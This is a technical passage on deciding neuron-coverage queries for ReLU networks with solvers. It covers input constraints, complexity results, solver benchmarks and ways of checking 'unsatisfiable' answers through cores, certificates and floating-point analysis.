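No such equations exist for photographs. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the network's domain. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for a network that classifies animals, even though the network will still output an animal label. Nobody knows how to write "a person would recognize an animal here" as a formula over pixels. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk on certifying networks for aircraft, Cofer (2023) limits "simple" domains to a few sensor readings, each with a minimum and a maximum, and explicitly excludes images.

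One way around the problem is to start from a real image r and permit only inputs close to it. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel:

‖x − r‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − rᵢ| ≤ ε

A solver can easily handle the constraint that each pixel stay within ε of its original value. Sun and colleagues write it as two linear inequalities per pixel, which narrow the pixel's range. Narrower ranges usually speed up the search because more ReLUs stay active, or stay inactive, for every allowed input. When ε is small, the input the solver finds looks like the original image with faint changes.

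The L0 distance counts how many pixels differ, however large the differences are:

‖x − r‖₀ = the number of pixels i with xᵢ ≠ rᵢ ≤ k

To express this for pixels between 0 and 1, the tester adds an on/off variable dᵢ for each pixel, requires −dᵢ ≤ xᵢ − rᵢ ≤ dᵢ, and limits the sum of the dᵢ to at most k. A pixel keeps its original value if dᵢ is 0 and can take any value in its range if dᵢ is 1. The witness is the original image with a few altered pixels, which may stand out as bright or dark specks.

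These on/off choices make the L0 distance computationally demanding. An image of 784 pixels has 784 ways to choose one pixel, 306,936 ways to choose two and about 80 million ways to choose three. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a related problem, finding the smallest number of pixel changes that alters a network's classification, is NP-hard.

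The two distances can give opposite answers. Suppose the real example for the two-input network is (1, 0.2). If neither input may change by more than 0.1, their sum is at most 1.3 and neuron a₁ is unreachable. If one input may change freely, (1, 0.95) is a witness. The straight-line distance, L2, is less convenient than either because it involves squares, and Sun and colleagues note that it doesn't fit into linear programming.

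Any proof obtained this way covers only the neighborhood of one image. To cover a whole dataset, the tester needs a query for each image or one query that joins all the neighborhoods with "or". Even then, large parts of the valid input space may lie far from every image in the dataset and so remain unchecked. Riccio and Tonella raise this objection to test generators that make small changes to existing images.

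### Learned models of valid inputs

A tester can also train a second network on real data and use it to judge which inputs are valid. The simplest way is to filter the test generator's output after it has finished. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) filtered inputs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise. For handwritten digits, they set the cutoff for validity at the value that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing.

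The filter rejected every test that Sun and colleagues' tool, DeepConcolic, had generated from a single starting image. It also rejected many tests from Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore. On a digit classifier with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's valid tests covered 20 neurons, and adding the invalid ones raised this to 29. Other valid images may cover some or all of the extra nine.

Filtering adds no work for the solver. However, when the filter rejects a witness, the tester still doesn't know whether a realistic image can activate the neuron, because a different witness might pass. The tester has to put the learned model into the formula to make the solver search only among realistic images.

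*Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes doing this with a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. The generator's output becomes the classifier's input, and the two form a single network. In a coverage query, the solver chooses the generator's input v, the formulas compute the image x = G(v), and the target condition applies to a neuron of the classifier. The input constraints are ranges on v. In *Generate and Verify* (2020), part of v describes the scene, so the tester can also read from a witness what situation the image shows.

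Putting a generator in front of the classifier can sharply reduce the number of free inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a generator produces images of the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The images measure up to 64 by 64 pixels, but the generator takes only five inputs: the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. However, every query must then include all the generator's ReLUs, even a query about the classifier's first hidden layer, which needed no ReLUs under simple ranges. The combined networks in this benchmark have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

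Abu Zaid and colleagues designed their generator to suit the solver. It is a flow model, which can be run in both directions and assigns each image a probability density, a measure of how typical the image is. The model is piecewise linear, so linear arithmetic can describe it exactly. The tester can restrict the search to the most typical images by limiting the sum |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, which also takes only linear inequalities. With this restriction, the low-confidence images the solver found looked like a 7 and an 8.

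They measured solving time in 2024 by having Marabou, a solver for neural networks, prove that a classifier labels every image in a region as 0. The time grew roughly in line with the classifier's depth and was only seconds even with 15 layers. Larger regions were much harder. Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region that a faster but less precise method handled in 20 milliseconds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) widens the choice of generator by presenting a verification method that can also handle curved activation functions.

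A generator can produce bad images, so the tester still has to inspect the witness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that a counterexample may reveal a failure of the generative model instead of the network under test. Such a counterexample can still be useful, because it shows where the generator needs more training data.

### Constraints that are too tight

If the constraints are too loose, the solver can return unrealistic inputs, which a person can often spot. Constraints that are too tight cause an error that is harder to notice, because the solver returns "unsatisfiable" even though a real input would activate the neuron. In the extreme case, the constraints contradict each other and exclude every input.

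Learned models are prone to excluding valid inputs. The filter that Dola and colleagues built rejected 0.3% of real test images of handwritten digits and 2.4% of real photographs of house numbers. Riccio and Tonella found that two such filters agreed with the judgments of 220 people 78% of the time. One weakness was with simple images that people recognized even though they differed from the training data. A generator inside the formula has the same problem, since the solver can find only images that the generator can produce. *VeriFlow*'s digit experiment searched only the most typical 1% of images, so by the model's own estimate it excluded 99% of real digits. Raising the 1% limit admits more real digits but gives the solver a larger region to search.

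Constraints from physics can also exclude real inputs if they were written for another purpose. Suppose two aircraft are 1,000 feet apart vertically and five seconds from their closest approach. The VerticalCAS limit excludes this encounter because it can't lead to a near collision, even though it could easily happen and the network would have to process it. If some neuron responds only to encounters like this, a coverage query with the limit would find no input that activates it, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the neuron never activates in flight. The rule about aircraft moving apart has the same effect, and it also ignores the possibility that a descending aircraft starts to climb. For a coverage query, the tester should keep only the constraints that exclude impossible encounters.

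With little effort, the tester can check the constraints against real inputs that were not used to set them. If any real input violates the constraints, they are too tight. After loosening them, the tester can keep the old witnesses but has to repeat every query that came back "unsatisfiable".

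## How solvers decide the query, and how large a network they can handle

As we saw earlier, a query about a neuron in the first hidden layer needs no solver if each input has its own separate range. If input i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the neuron's highest possible pre-activation is

b + Σ max(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

where b is the bias, wᵢ is the weight on input i, and the sum runs over all inputs. Because the inputs vary independently, a single valid input attains all of these maximums at once, so the formula is exact. For neuron a₁ of the example network, whose pre-activation is x₁ + x₂ − 1.9, it gives −1.9 + 1 + 1 = 0.1, which is the value at the witness (1, 1).

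From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons. These outputs all depend on the same x₁ and x₂, so they can't vary independently, and the formula is no longer exact.

### Bounds and undecided neurons

The formula still gives a safe estimate in later layers. Neuron b adds a₁ and a₂ and subtracts 1.05. Since a₁ is at most 0.1 and a₂ is at most 1, the pre-activation of b is at most 0.05. Limits computed this way, layer by layer, are called interval bounds. An upper limit of zero or less would have proved b unreachable. The limit of 0.05 is too loose to prove this, even though the true maximum is −0.05.

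Interval bounds also show which ReLUs the solver can simplify. If a neuron's lower limit is above zero, it is always active and its output equals its pre-activation. If its upper limit is zero or less, its output is always zero. Either way the neuron is stable, and the "or" disappears from its formula. The pre-activation of a₁ ranges from −1.9 to 0.1 and that of a₂ from −1 to 1, so both neurons remain undecided. Every undecided ReLU doubles the maximum number of cases, so the maximum is 1,024 for 10 of them and more than a billion for 30.

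The number of undecided ReLUs therefore matters more than the number of neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, one set of queries in the 2026 VNN-COMP contest uses networks rewritten by a program called Relusplitter, which turns stable neurons into undecided ones. Each rewritten network computes the same output as the original for every input, but is harder for verifiers to analyze.

### Splitting into cases

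A general SMT solver has two parts. One part handles the logic and chooses whether each ReLU is on or off. The other checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution, usually with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. On neuron b, the search could go like this:

1. The solver assumes that a₁ is inactive. Then a₁ is zero and the pre-activation of b is a₂ − 1.05, which is at most −0.05. The query requires a positive value, so this case is impossible.
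2. The solver now knows that a₁ must be active, which means x₁ + x₂ > 1.9. Neither input can exceed 1, so both must exceed 0.9. Their difference is then below 0.1, and so is a₂. The pre-activation of b is below 0.1 + 0.1 − 1.05 = −0.85, so this case is impossible too.
3. There is no third option for a₁, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

In this search, the solver never split on a₂ because new bounds ruled out each case early. Without those bounds, it would split on both neurons and reach four infeasible linear programs, one for each row of the earlier table.

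The order of the splits affects how many cases the solver has to check. If it starts with a₂, it can rule out the inactive case immediately. But if a₂ is active, the upper limit for b is still 0.05, so the solver also has to split on a₁, which makes three cases instead of two. In a network with hundreds of undecided ReLUs, a poor order can make the search far longer, so solvers use rules of thumb to choose the next neuron.

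### Tighter bounds

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Interval bounds record only the range of each neuron and forget how its value depends on the input. A more precise method encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, use three inequalities for this, where l and u are the limits on the pre-activation z:

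a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of a against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the ReLU's true values and some points the ReLU can't produce. Replacing the ReLU with this triangle is called a relaxation. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the real one.

On the example network, the third inequality becomes a₁ ≤ 0.05(x₁ + x₂) for the first neuron and a₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1) for the second. Adding them and subtracting 1.05 gives

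zb ≤ 0.55x₁ − 0.45x₂ − 0.55

The right-hand side is a linear formula in the inputs, so the method for first-layer neurons gives its exact maximum, which is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0. The query requires a value above zero, so the solver has proved that neuron b is unreachable without splitting. If the bias of b were −1.04 instead of −1.05, the limit would be 0.01, and the solver would have to split even though the true maximum would be −0.04.

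CROWN, a widely used method, calculates such limits by working backward from the target to the inputs, as the example did. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the lower line. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below the ReLU, so the program searches for the values of α that give the tightest final limit. This doesn't change the limit for neuron b, because both of its weights are positive and the calculation uses only the upper lines. It matters when a weight is negative, because a low value of the neuron it multiplies then raises the target.

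LeCates and Wu (2026) present Luna, a C++ program for these methods, in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. Luna first calculates interval bounds to find the stable neurons, then applies the slower methods only where undecided neurons remain. It also skips the slower methods for the first layer, where interval bounds are exact. Because the lines that enclose a ReLU depend on the bounds of its pre-activation, Luna has to calculate bounds for hidden neurons as well as outputs. Any hidden neuron with an upper bound of zero or less is unreachable, so one run can settle many neurons for coverage analysis.

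LeCates and Wu tested Luna on 11 sets of queries from the 2025 contest, with a limit of 300 seconds per query. On ordinary processors, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 queries, while auto_LiRPA, the most widely used program of this kind, finished 1,887. Luna took 1.4 seconds on average on networks with 300 ReLUs. On a graphics processor, both programs finished every query, and Luna took about 13 seconds on average for image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters. Finishing a query means only that the program returned bounds. If the upper bound for a target neuron is positive, as it was for b with interval bounds, we still don't know whether any input activates the neuron.

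### Delaying the split

When Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex in 2017, solvers usually chose each ReLU's state before doing the arithmetic. This scales badly because, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains, the logical part of the solver may try every combination of states and call the simplex method for each one. Reluplex postpones choosing states for as long as possible.

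The simplex method gives every variable a tentative value and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex does the same for ReLUs. For example, a neuron may temporarily have a pre-activation of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible in the real network. Reluplex then changes one of the two values to match the other, which may violate another constraint that then needs repair. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times.

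Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden neurons and an output that always equals the input. The input can range from 0 to 1, and the query requires an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, corrects the hidden neuron that this makes inconsistent, and then sets the input to 0.5, which gives a solution without splitting. On larger networks it did split, but after it had chosen states for about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often determined the states of all the others.

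Wu and colleagues point out that repairing a ReLU can violate the linear constraints, and repairing those can break the ReLU again, so Reluplex may cycle between the two repairs until it splits. Their alternative measures how far a tentative solution is from a real one. For each ReLU, the error is the smaller of a − z and a, which is zero exactly when the ReLU's output is correct.

Suppose neuron b has the bias of −1.04. The relaxed query allows the input (1, 0) with a₁ = 0.05 and a₂ = 1, which would give b a pre-activation of 0.01. In the real network, a₁ is zero at that input, so the solution has an error of 0.05. The method tries activation patterns at random, favoring those with a smaller total error, and uses linear programming to minimize the error for each one. A total of zero means it has found a genuine witness. If the target neuron is unreachable, the total never reaches zero, and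 the solver must complete the proof by splitting. Wu and colleagues built the method into Marabou, a solver for neural networks, which sped up the search considerably.

### Learning from contradictions

When a case is impossible, the solver can work out which choices caused the contradiction. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a search has made eight nested splits when it finds a conflict caused by the fifth. It can immediately undo the sixth, seventh and eighth splits instead of trying their alternatives.

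Modern SMT solvers also store the cause as a new rule, or clause, a technique called clause learning. Suppose a network has 100 undecided ReLUs, and the solver finds that neuron 3 can't be active while neuron 7 is inactive. The new clause excludes a quarter of all combinations, including many that the search would otherwise have reached later.

According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), Reluplex lost much of the benefit of clause learning because, like Planet, another early solver for neural networks, it moved the ReLU choices out of the logical part of the solver, where that learning takes place. Marabou doesn't use clause learning either. Duong and colleagues' solver, NeuralSAT, puts the choices back and combines them with tight bounds. In their worked example, a network with two hidden ReLUs, the solver guesses that one neuron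 is inactive and finds a contradiction. It learns that this neuron must be active, and the new bounds then show that the other must be active too. That leads to a second contradiction, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" after a single guess.

NeuralSAT can also abandon a search that is going badly and restart with a different order of splits, keeping the clauses it has learned. On one difficult set of queries, clause learning and restarts together increased the number of queries it solved by 53%.

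### What NP-completeness implies

These techniques reduce the number of cases, but none guarantees a quick answer. The coverage problem is NP-complete, as Sun and colleagues noted, and the proof shows where the difficulty comes from. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network with one hidden layer. Solving the puzzle means setting each unknown to true or false so that every condition, such as "p or q or not r", is met.

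Each unknown becomes an input x between 0 and 1, with two hidden neurons, max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½). Their sum is ½ if x is 0 or 1 and smaller in between. Each condition becomes one more neuron. For "p or q or not r" it is max(0, r − p − q), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The output adds the paired neurons and subtracts the condition neurons. With n unknowns, the output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds. A fast way to tell whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that in general.

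In a coverage query, the value must be strictly above a threshold. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this version is also NP-hard (at least as hard as every NP-complete problem) for a network with one hidden layer and any fixed threshold, even if the inputs have limited ranges. The pre-activation of a neuron in the second hidden layer is the output of such a network, so the query is hard in the worst case for that layer, although a single sum answers it for the first.

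Sälzer and Lange also found mistakes in the proof that Katz and colleagues published. For example, one part of the construction was supposed to force inputs close to 0 or 1, but it allowed every value between them. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, and the result still holds.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the proof uses networks whose weights were chosen to encode a puzzle, so it does not predict how long a query about a particular trained network will take. A tester also cannot rule out hard cases by inspecting the weights. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias takes one of only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). They also prove that the problem is easy when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because the solver can then check every activation pattern with linear programming. In practice, the same reasoning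 applies when the limit is on the number of undecided ReLUs.

Having few inputs also helps. With two inputs, a straight line separates the inputs that turn a first-layer neuron on from those that leave it off. The lines for 100 such neurons divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ activation patterns can occur. For networks with n neurons in each hidden layer, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a general bound in which the number of regions grows at most like n raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers.

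Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a widely used conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time), Froese and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case than going through these regions one by one. For an image with 784 pixels, the rule gives no useful limit, since 100 neurons could in principle show all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Froese and colleagues show that depth is a separate source of difficulty, since a deep network can be NP-hard to analyze even if it has only one input.

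### Measured running times

Before Katz and colleagues published Reluplex in 2017, dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that warn unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. To compare Reluplex with other solvers, they ran eight queries, each with a four-hour limit, that asked whether a particular output could reach a given value. This is almost the same as asking whether a neuron can exceed a threshold. All eight queries were satisfiable.

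| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Time for solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | general SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | general SMT | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | general SMT | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | general SMT | 2 of 8 | 34 minutes and 2.7 hours |
| Gurobi | linear and integer programming | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | SMT with built-in ReLUs | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was fast on queries that didn't require splitting and ran out of time on the rest. Katz and colleagues say the general SMT solvers did poorly because they have no built-in support for ReLUs and calculate with exact fractions, which is at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic.

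Reluplex took much longer to prove that something is impossible. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, taking 2.7 hours per network on average, and ran out of time on the other four. Coverage queries may show the same pattern, with the solver quickly finding an input that activates a reachable neuron but taking much longer to prove that a neuron is unreachable.

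General SMT solvers still had trouble with small networks in 2022. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues checked a simple statement about the outputs of a network with 38 ReLUs. MathSAT took 43 minutes, while Z3 needed more than five days on the same problem. A tester whose query times out may therefore get an answer by switching solvers.

Böing and colleagues then tried listing all the activation patterns that can occur and checking the statement on each. They built up the patterns layer by layer and discarded any partial pattern that no input can produce. Without this filtering, even 19 ReLUs were too many, since they have 524,288 possible patterns. For the network with 38 ReLUs, making the list took 15 hours, but checking the statement against it took less than five and a half minutes.

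Coverage analysis could benefit from this because it involves many queries about the same network. If every query took as long as that one, using the list would take less total time after about 24 queries, and the network has 38 neurons. But many coverage queries are easier because they concern early layers, so MathSAT might still be faster overall.

More recent results with general encodings are better but still modest. For example, Kolárik and colleagues reported timeouts in 2026. Specialized tools have produced the largest gains.

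### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP shows what these specialized tools can do. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026 cover 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 queries, and these are the results for the top four tools and a simple baseline:

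| Tool | Queries solved | Share | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 998 | 1,639 |
| SuperSimple (baseline) | 1,551 | 46% | 1,007 | 544 |

The leading tools calculate CROWN-style bounds on graphics processors and split when the bounds aren't tight enough. Vibecheck came second, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. SuperSimple never splits. It searches for a solution by following the gradient and, if that fails, uses bounds to try to prove that none exists. It found 85% as many solutions as the winner but only 27% as many proofs that no solution exists, so splitting and other refinements matter most for unsatisfiable queries.

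The competition networks are far larger than those of 2017. Some fully connected image classifiers have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons each, and one convolutional network has 138 million parameters. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

A tester can apply these tools to a hidden neuron by cutting off the network after that neuron's pre-activation and treating that value as the output. But a success rate of 94% is probably too optimistic for coverage queries, because most of the competition's queries cover a small region around a known input or only part of the input space. In one set of image queries, each color value may change by only 1/255. Small regions leave fewer ReLUs undecided. If the inputs of the example network may move by at most 0.1 from (1, 0.2) and must stay between 0 and 1, a₁ is always inactive and a₂ is always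 active. The solver can then settle neuron b without splitting, even with interval bounds alone.

The closest match to a coverage query is the benchmark set TLL Verify Bench, in which the solver must determine whether a single output can go above or below a given number anywhere in the permitted square of inputs. Some of its networks have tens of millions of parameters, but all have only two inputs and a special structure. Another set, cersyve, also covers the whole permitted space, for control systems with two to six inputs. Neither set shows how the tools would handle a query over every possible 784-pixel image.

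Even small regions can be too hard. To prepare one set of queries for the contest, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), and on 14% of the queries for the worst of the six networks, even though the networks had been specially trained to make their predictions provably stable.

### A network that hides a hash function

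Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle that amounts to a single coverage query. It released all the weights of a network that takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost every text. The challenge was to work out what the network does, which in practice meant finding a text that makes the output positive. The firm's staff had designed the network by hand instead of training it, using whole-number weights and about 2,500 linear layers.

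The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number v and its target t, the network calculates

max(0, v − t − 1) − 2 max(0, v − t) + max(0, v − t + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals t and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is positive only if all 16 numbers match.

A university student named Alex wrote the network as an integer program, with an on/off variable for each ReLU, but the solver didn't finish. Alex then merged neurons that only passed on a value, removed ReLUs that could never receive a negative number, and combined duplicates. This shrank the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next, Alex calculated bounds layer by layer and found that many neurons could take only a few values, such as 0 or 1. This let Alex use a SAT solver, which works only with true-or-false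 variables. After a day, the solver had reduced the number of variables from 200,000 to 20,000, but it got no further.

Alex eventually noticed that the layer sizes repeated 32 times and guessed that the network was computing a hash function, which turns a text into a fixed-length code designed to be hard to reverse. Alex then compared the network's internal values with known functions and identified the function as MD5. The 16 targets were the MD5 code of the secret text.

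A solver that was fast on every network could also reverse hash functions, so nobody should expect one to exist. But training is unlikely to produce anything like MD5, so the puzzle doesn't show how long queries about ordinary networks take. The puzzle's output neuron was reachable. Alex found the answer by trying pairs of words from a large list, because the puzzle contained hints that the text was two lowercase English words with a space between them.

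## What an unsatisfiable answer proves

An "unsatisfiable" answer for neuron b of the two-input example network proves that no real numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 give b a positive pre-activation, provided that the network has exactly the weights in the formulas and computes without rounding. Testers usually want to conclude more broadly that b stays inactive on every valid input to the deployed network. That conclusion can be false even when the solver's answer is correct, and solvers sometimes return wrong answers.

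Errors are easier to catch when the answer is "satisfiable", because the tester can run the witness through the real network and look at the neuron. In the VNN-COMP contest, Kaulen and colleagues recompute the network's output for each submitted solution, because some tools reported outputs that differed from the network's own. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated two sets of the contest's queries into C programs and reran the known solutions. For 2 of the 208 queries that had solutions, none of the known solutions worked in the C version.

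An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no input to run, so it needs other checks.

### Contradictory constraints

Suppose a tester requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.9 to exclude dark images and also requires x₁ ≤ 0.8 for another reason. Since x₂ can't exceed 1, the sum can't exceed 1.8, so no input meets both requirements. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every neuron, including a₂, which activates on the ordinary input (1, 0).

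To check for this, the tester deletes the target condition and solves again. The answer should be "satisfiable", because any valid input is now a solution. One such query is enough for all neurons that share the same input constraints.

Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold at once. *MUC-G4* defines a core as minimal if removing any one of its constraints makes the rest satisfiable. In the example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.9, x₁ ≤ 0.8 and x₂ ≤ 1 form a minimal core. The target condition is not in this core, so the other constraints conflict even without it. If the solver returns a core that contains the target condition, the tester should still run the query without that condition, because the query may have another core that does not contain it.

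Cores are useful even when the constraints are sound. The original query for neuron b has ten constraints, counting each limit on an input separately. Its minimal core contains all of them except x₁ ≥ 0. Neuron b therefore stays inactive even if x₁ is negative, and the tester can lower that limit without running the solver again. Removing any of the other three limits would make b reachable. If a core contained no input constraints, the neuron would be inactive on every possible input.

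*MUC-G4* reuses minimal cores to save work when a network is compressed. During the original search, it records the smallest set of neuron states behind each contradiction, for example that neurons 3 and 7 can't both be inactive. It then checks whether those sets are still contradictory in the compressed network. On ACAS Xu networks stored with less precise weights, at least 90% of the cores in each proof remained valid. Results varied more for digit classifiers with 20% of their connections removed, where about one proof in six kept at most a fifth of its cores. Reusing cores made solving 14 times faster on average for the ACAS Xu networks and 9 times faster for the digit classifiers, although a few queries became much slower.

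If a developer compresses or retrains a network, an old proof that a neuron is unreachable does not count until the tester has checked it on the new weights.

### Mistakes in the encoding

The formulas may not match the real network. If an export script rounded the bias of a₁ from −1.9 to −2, its pre-activation would become x₁ + x₂ − 2, which is never positive. The solver would correctly return "unsatisfiable" for these formulas, even though (1, 1) activates the real neuron.

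One way to check the formulas is to fix their inputs to those of a real test and compare each neuron's value with its value in the running network. The formulas then allow only one value per neuron, so any difference larger than a rounding error reveals a mistake. At (1, 1), the faulty formulas give a₁ a pre-activation of 0 instead of 0.1.

Another way to check the encoding and the solver is to query neurons that the tests have already activated. If the tests activate 90 neurons with inputs that meet the input constraints, all 90 queries must return "satisfiable". An "unsatisfiable" answer to any of them means there is an error in the encoding or the solver.

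Both checks can miss mistakes that affect only unusual inputs. Suppose the encoding wrongly limits the pre-activation of a₁ to at most 0.05. The input (0.97, 0.97) gives 0.04 and passes, while (1, 1) exposes the error. Including inputs that push neurons close to their limits helps catch such mistakes.

### Bugs in the solver

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested solvers on queries with known solutions that are hard to find. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs while classifying nearly everything around them correctly. This gave them 206 solutions that strong search methods failed to find. Any solver that returned "unsatisfiable" for one of these queries was wrong.

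The well-known solvers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all failed. On one network with average pooling, a layer that averages neighboring values, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly ruled out all nine hidden solutions. The cause was a wrong assumption about pooling layers in auto_LiRPA, which both solvers use to calculate bounds. Its developers have since fixed the error. None of the solvers gave a false result on the fully connected networks.

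A tester can repeat an "unsatisfiable" query with a second solver, but this case shows that two solvers can share a bug. Agreement is stronger evidence if the solvers use different methods and code.

A more reliable check is a proof certificate, which a separate and much simpler program can verify. It relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For neuron b, the relaxation from the previous section provides the inequalities:

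| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| a₁ ≤ 0.05(x₁ + x₂) | 1 |
| a₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1) | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 0.55 |
| x₂ ≥ 0 | 0.45 |

Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results gives zb ≤ 0, because zb = a₁ + a₂ − 1.05. This contradicts the target condition zb > 0. The certificate is the list of these numbers, and the checking program only has to multiply and add. The program also needs short proofs of the bounds on z₁ and z₂ that the first two inequalities depend on.

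When the solver splits the problem into cases, the certificate is a tree. The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron and that the multipliers for every final case produce a contradiction, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. If the multipliers are exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes, rounding errors inside the solver can't lead the checker to accept a false proof.

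Checking one list of multipliers is fast. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Checking a whole proof can still be slow, because the number of cases, and therefore of lists, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues shrink proofs by deleting intermediate results that the solver stored but never needed. Depending on the set of queries, this on average made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the solving time.

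Few solvers can produce certificates, but a proof can come from another source. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave small networks to the language model GPT-6 Astra. In some tasks, Astra had to determine whether two ReLU networks agree on all permitted inputs, and give either an input where they differ or a certificate that a program could check. On verification tasks where the weights alone determined the answer, Astra attempted 15 separate problems once each and solved them all.

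A valid certificate shows only that the formulas contradict each other. It can't reveal that a weight is wrong or that the input constraints exclude every input.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most solvers reason about a network that calculates with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after nearly every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, stress that more precise arithmetic in the solver doesn't solve this problem, because the deployed network still rounds. The order of additions matters too. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is the sum

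16,777,216 + 3 − 16,777,216 − 3.5

The exact result is −0.5, so the neuron is inactive. Single precision, a very common number format for neural networks, keeps only 24 significant binary digits. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds the first sum to 16,777,220 and gets +0.5, which activates the neuron. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets −0.5. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

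Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for three ordinary image classifiers. Murray used a program that proves, in exact arithmetic, that no change to an image below a given size can alter its label, then searched for false proofs, where rounding lets such a change alter the label after all. In single precision, the search found false proofs only for sizes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit numbers, it found them for sizes up to 0.009. At the sizes researchers normally use, 0.141 to 0.3, it found none for real test images. It did find some after Murray added very large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, although the altered networks were almost as accurate as before.

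For a coverage query, the tester can add a safety margin by replacing the condition zb > 0 with zb > −0.01. Neuron b's highest pre-activation is −0.05, so the answer is still "unsatisfiable". With numbers this small, single-precision rounding changes the result by less than a millionth, so b stays inactive in the deployed network too. In a larger network, the tester needs to calculate a limit on the total rounding error, and Murray's paper gives a method for doing so.

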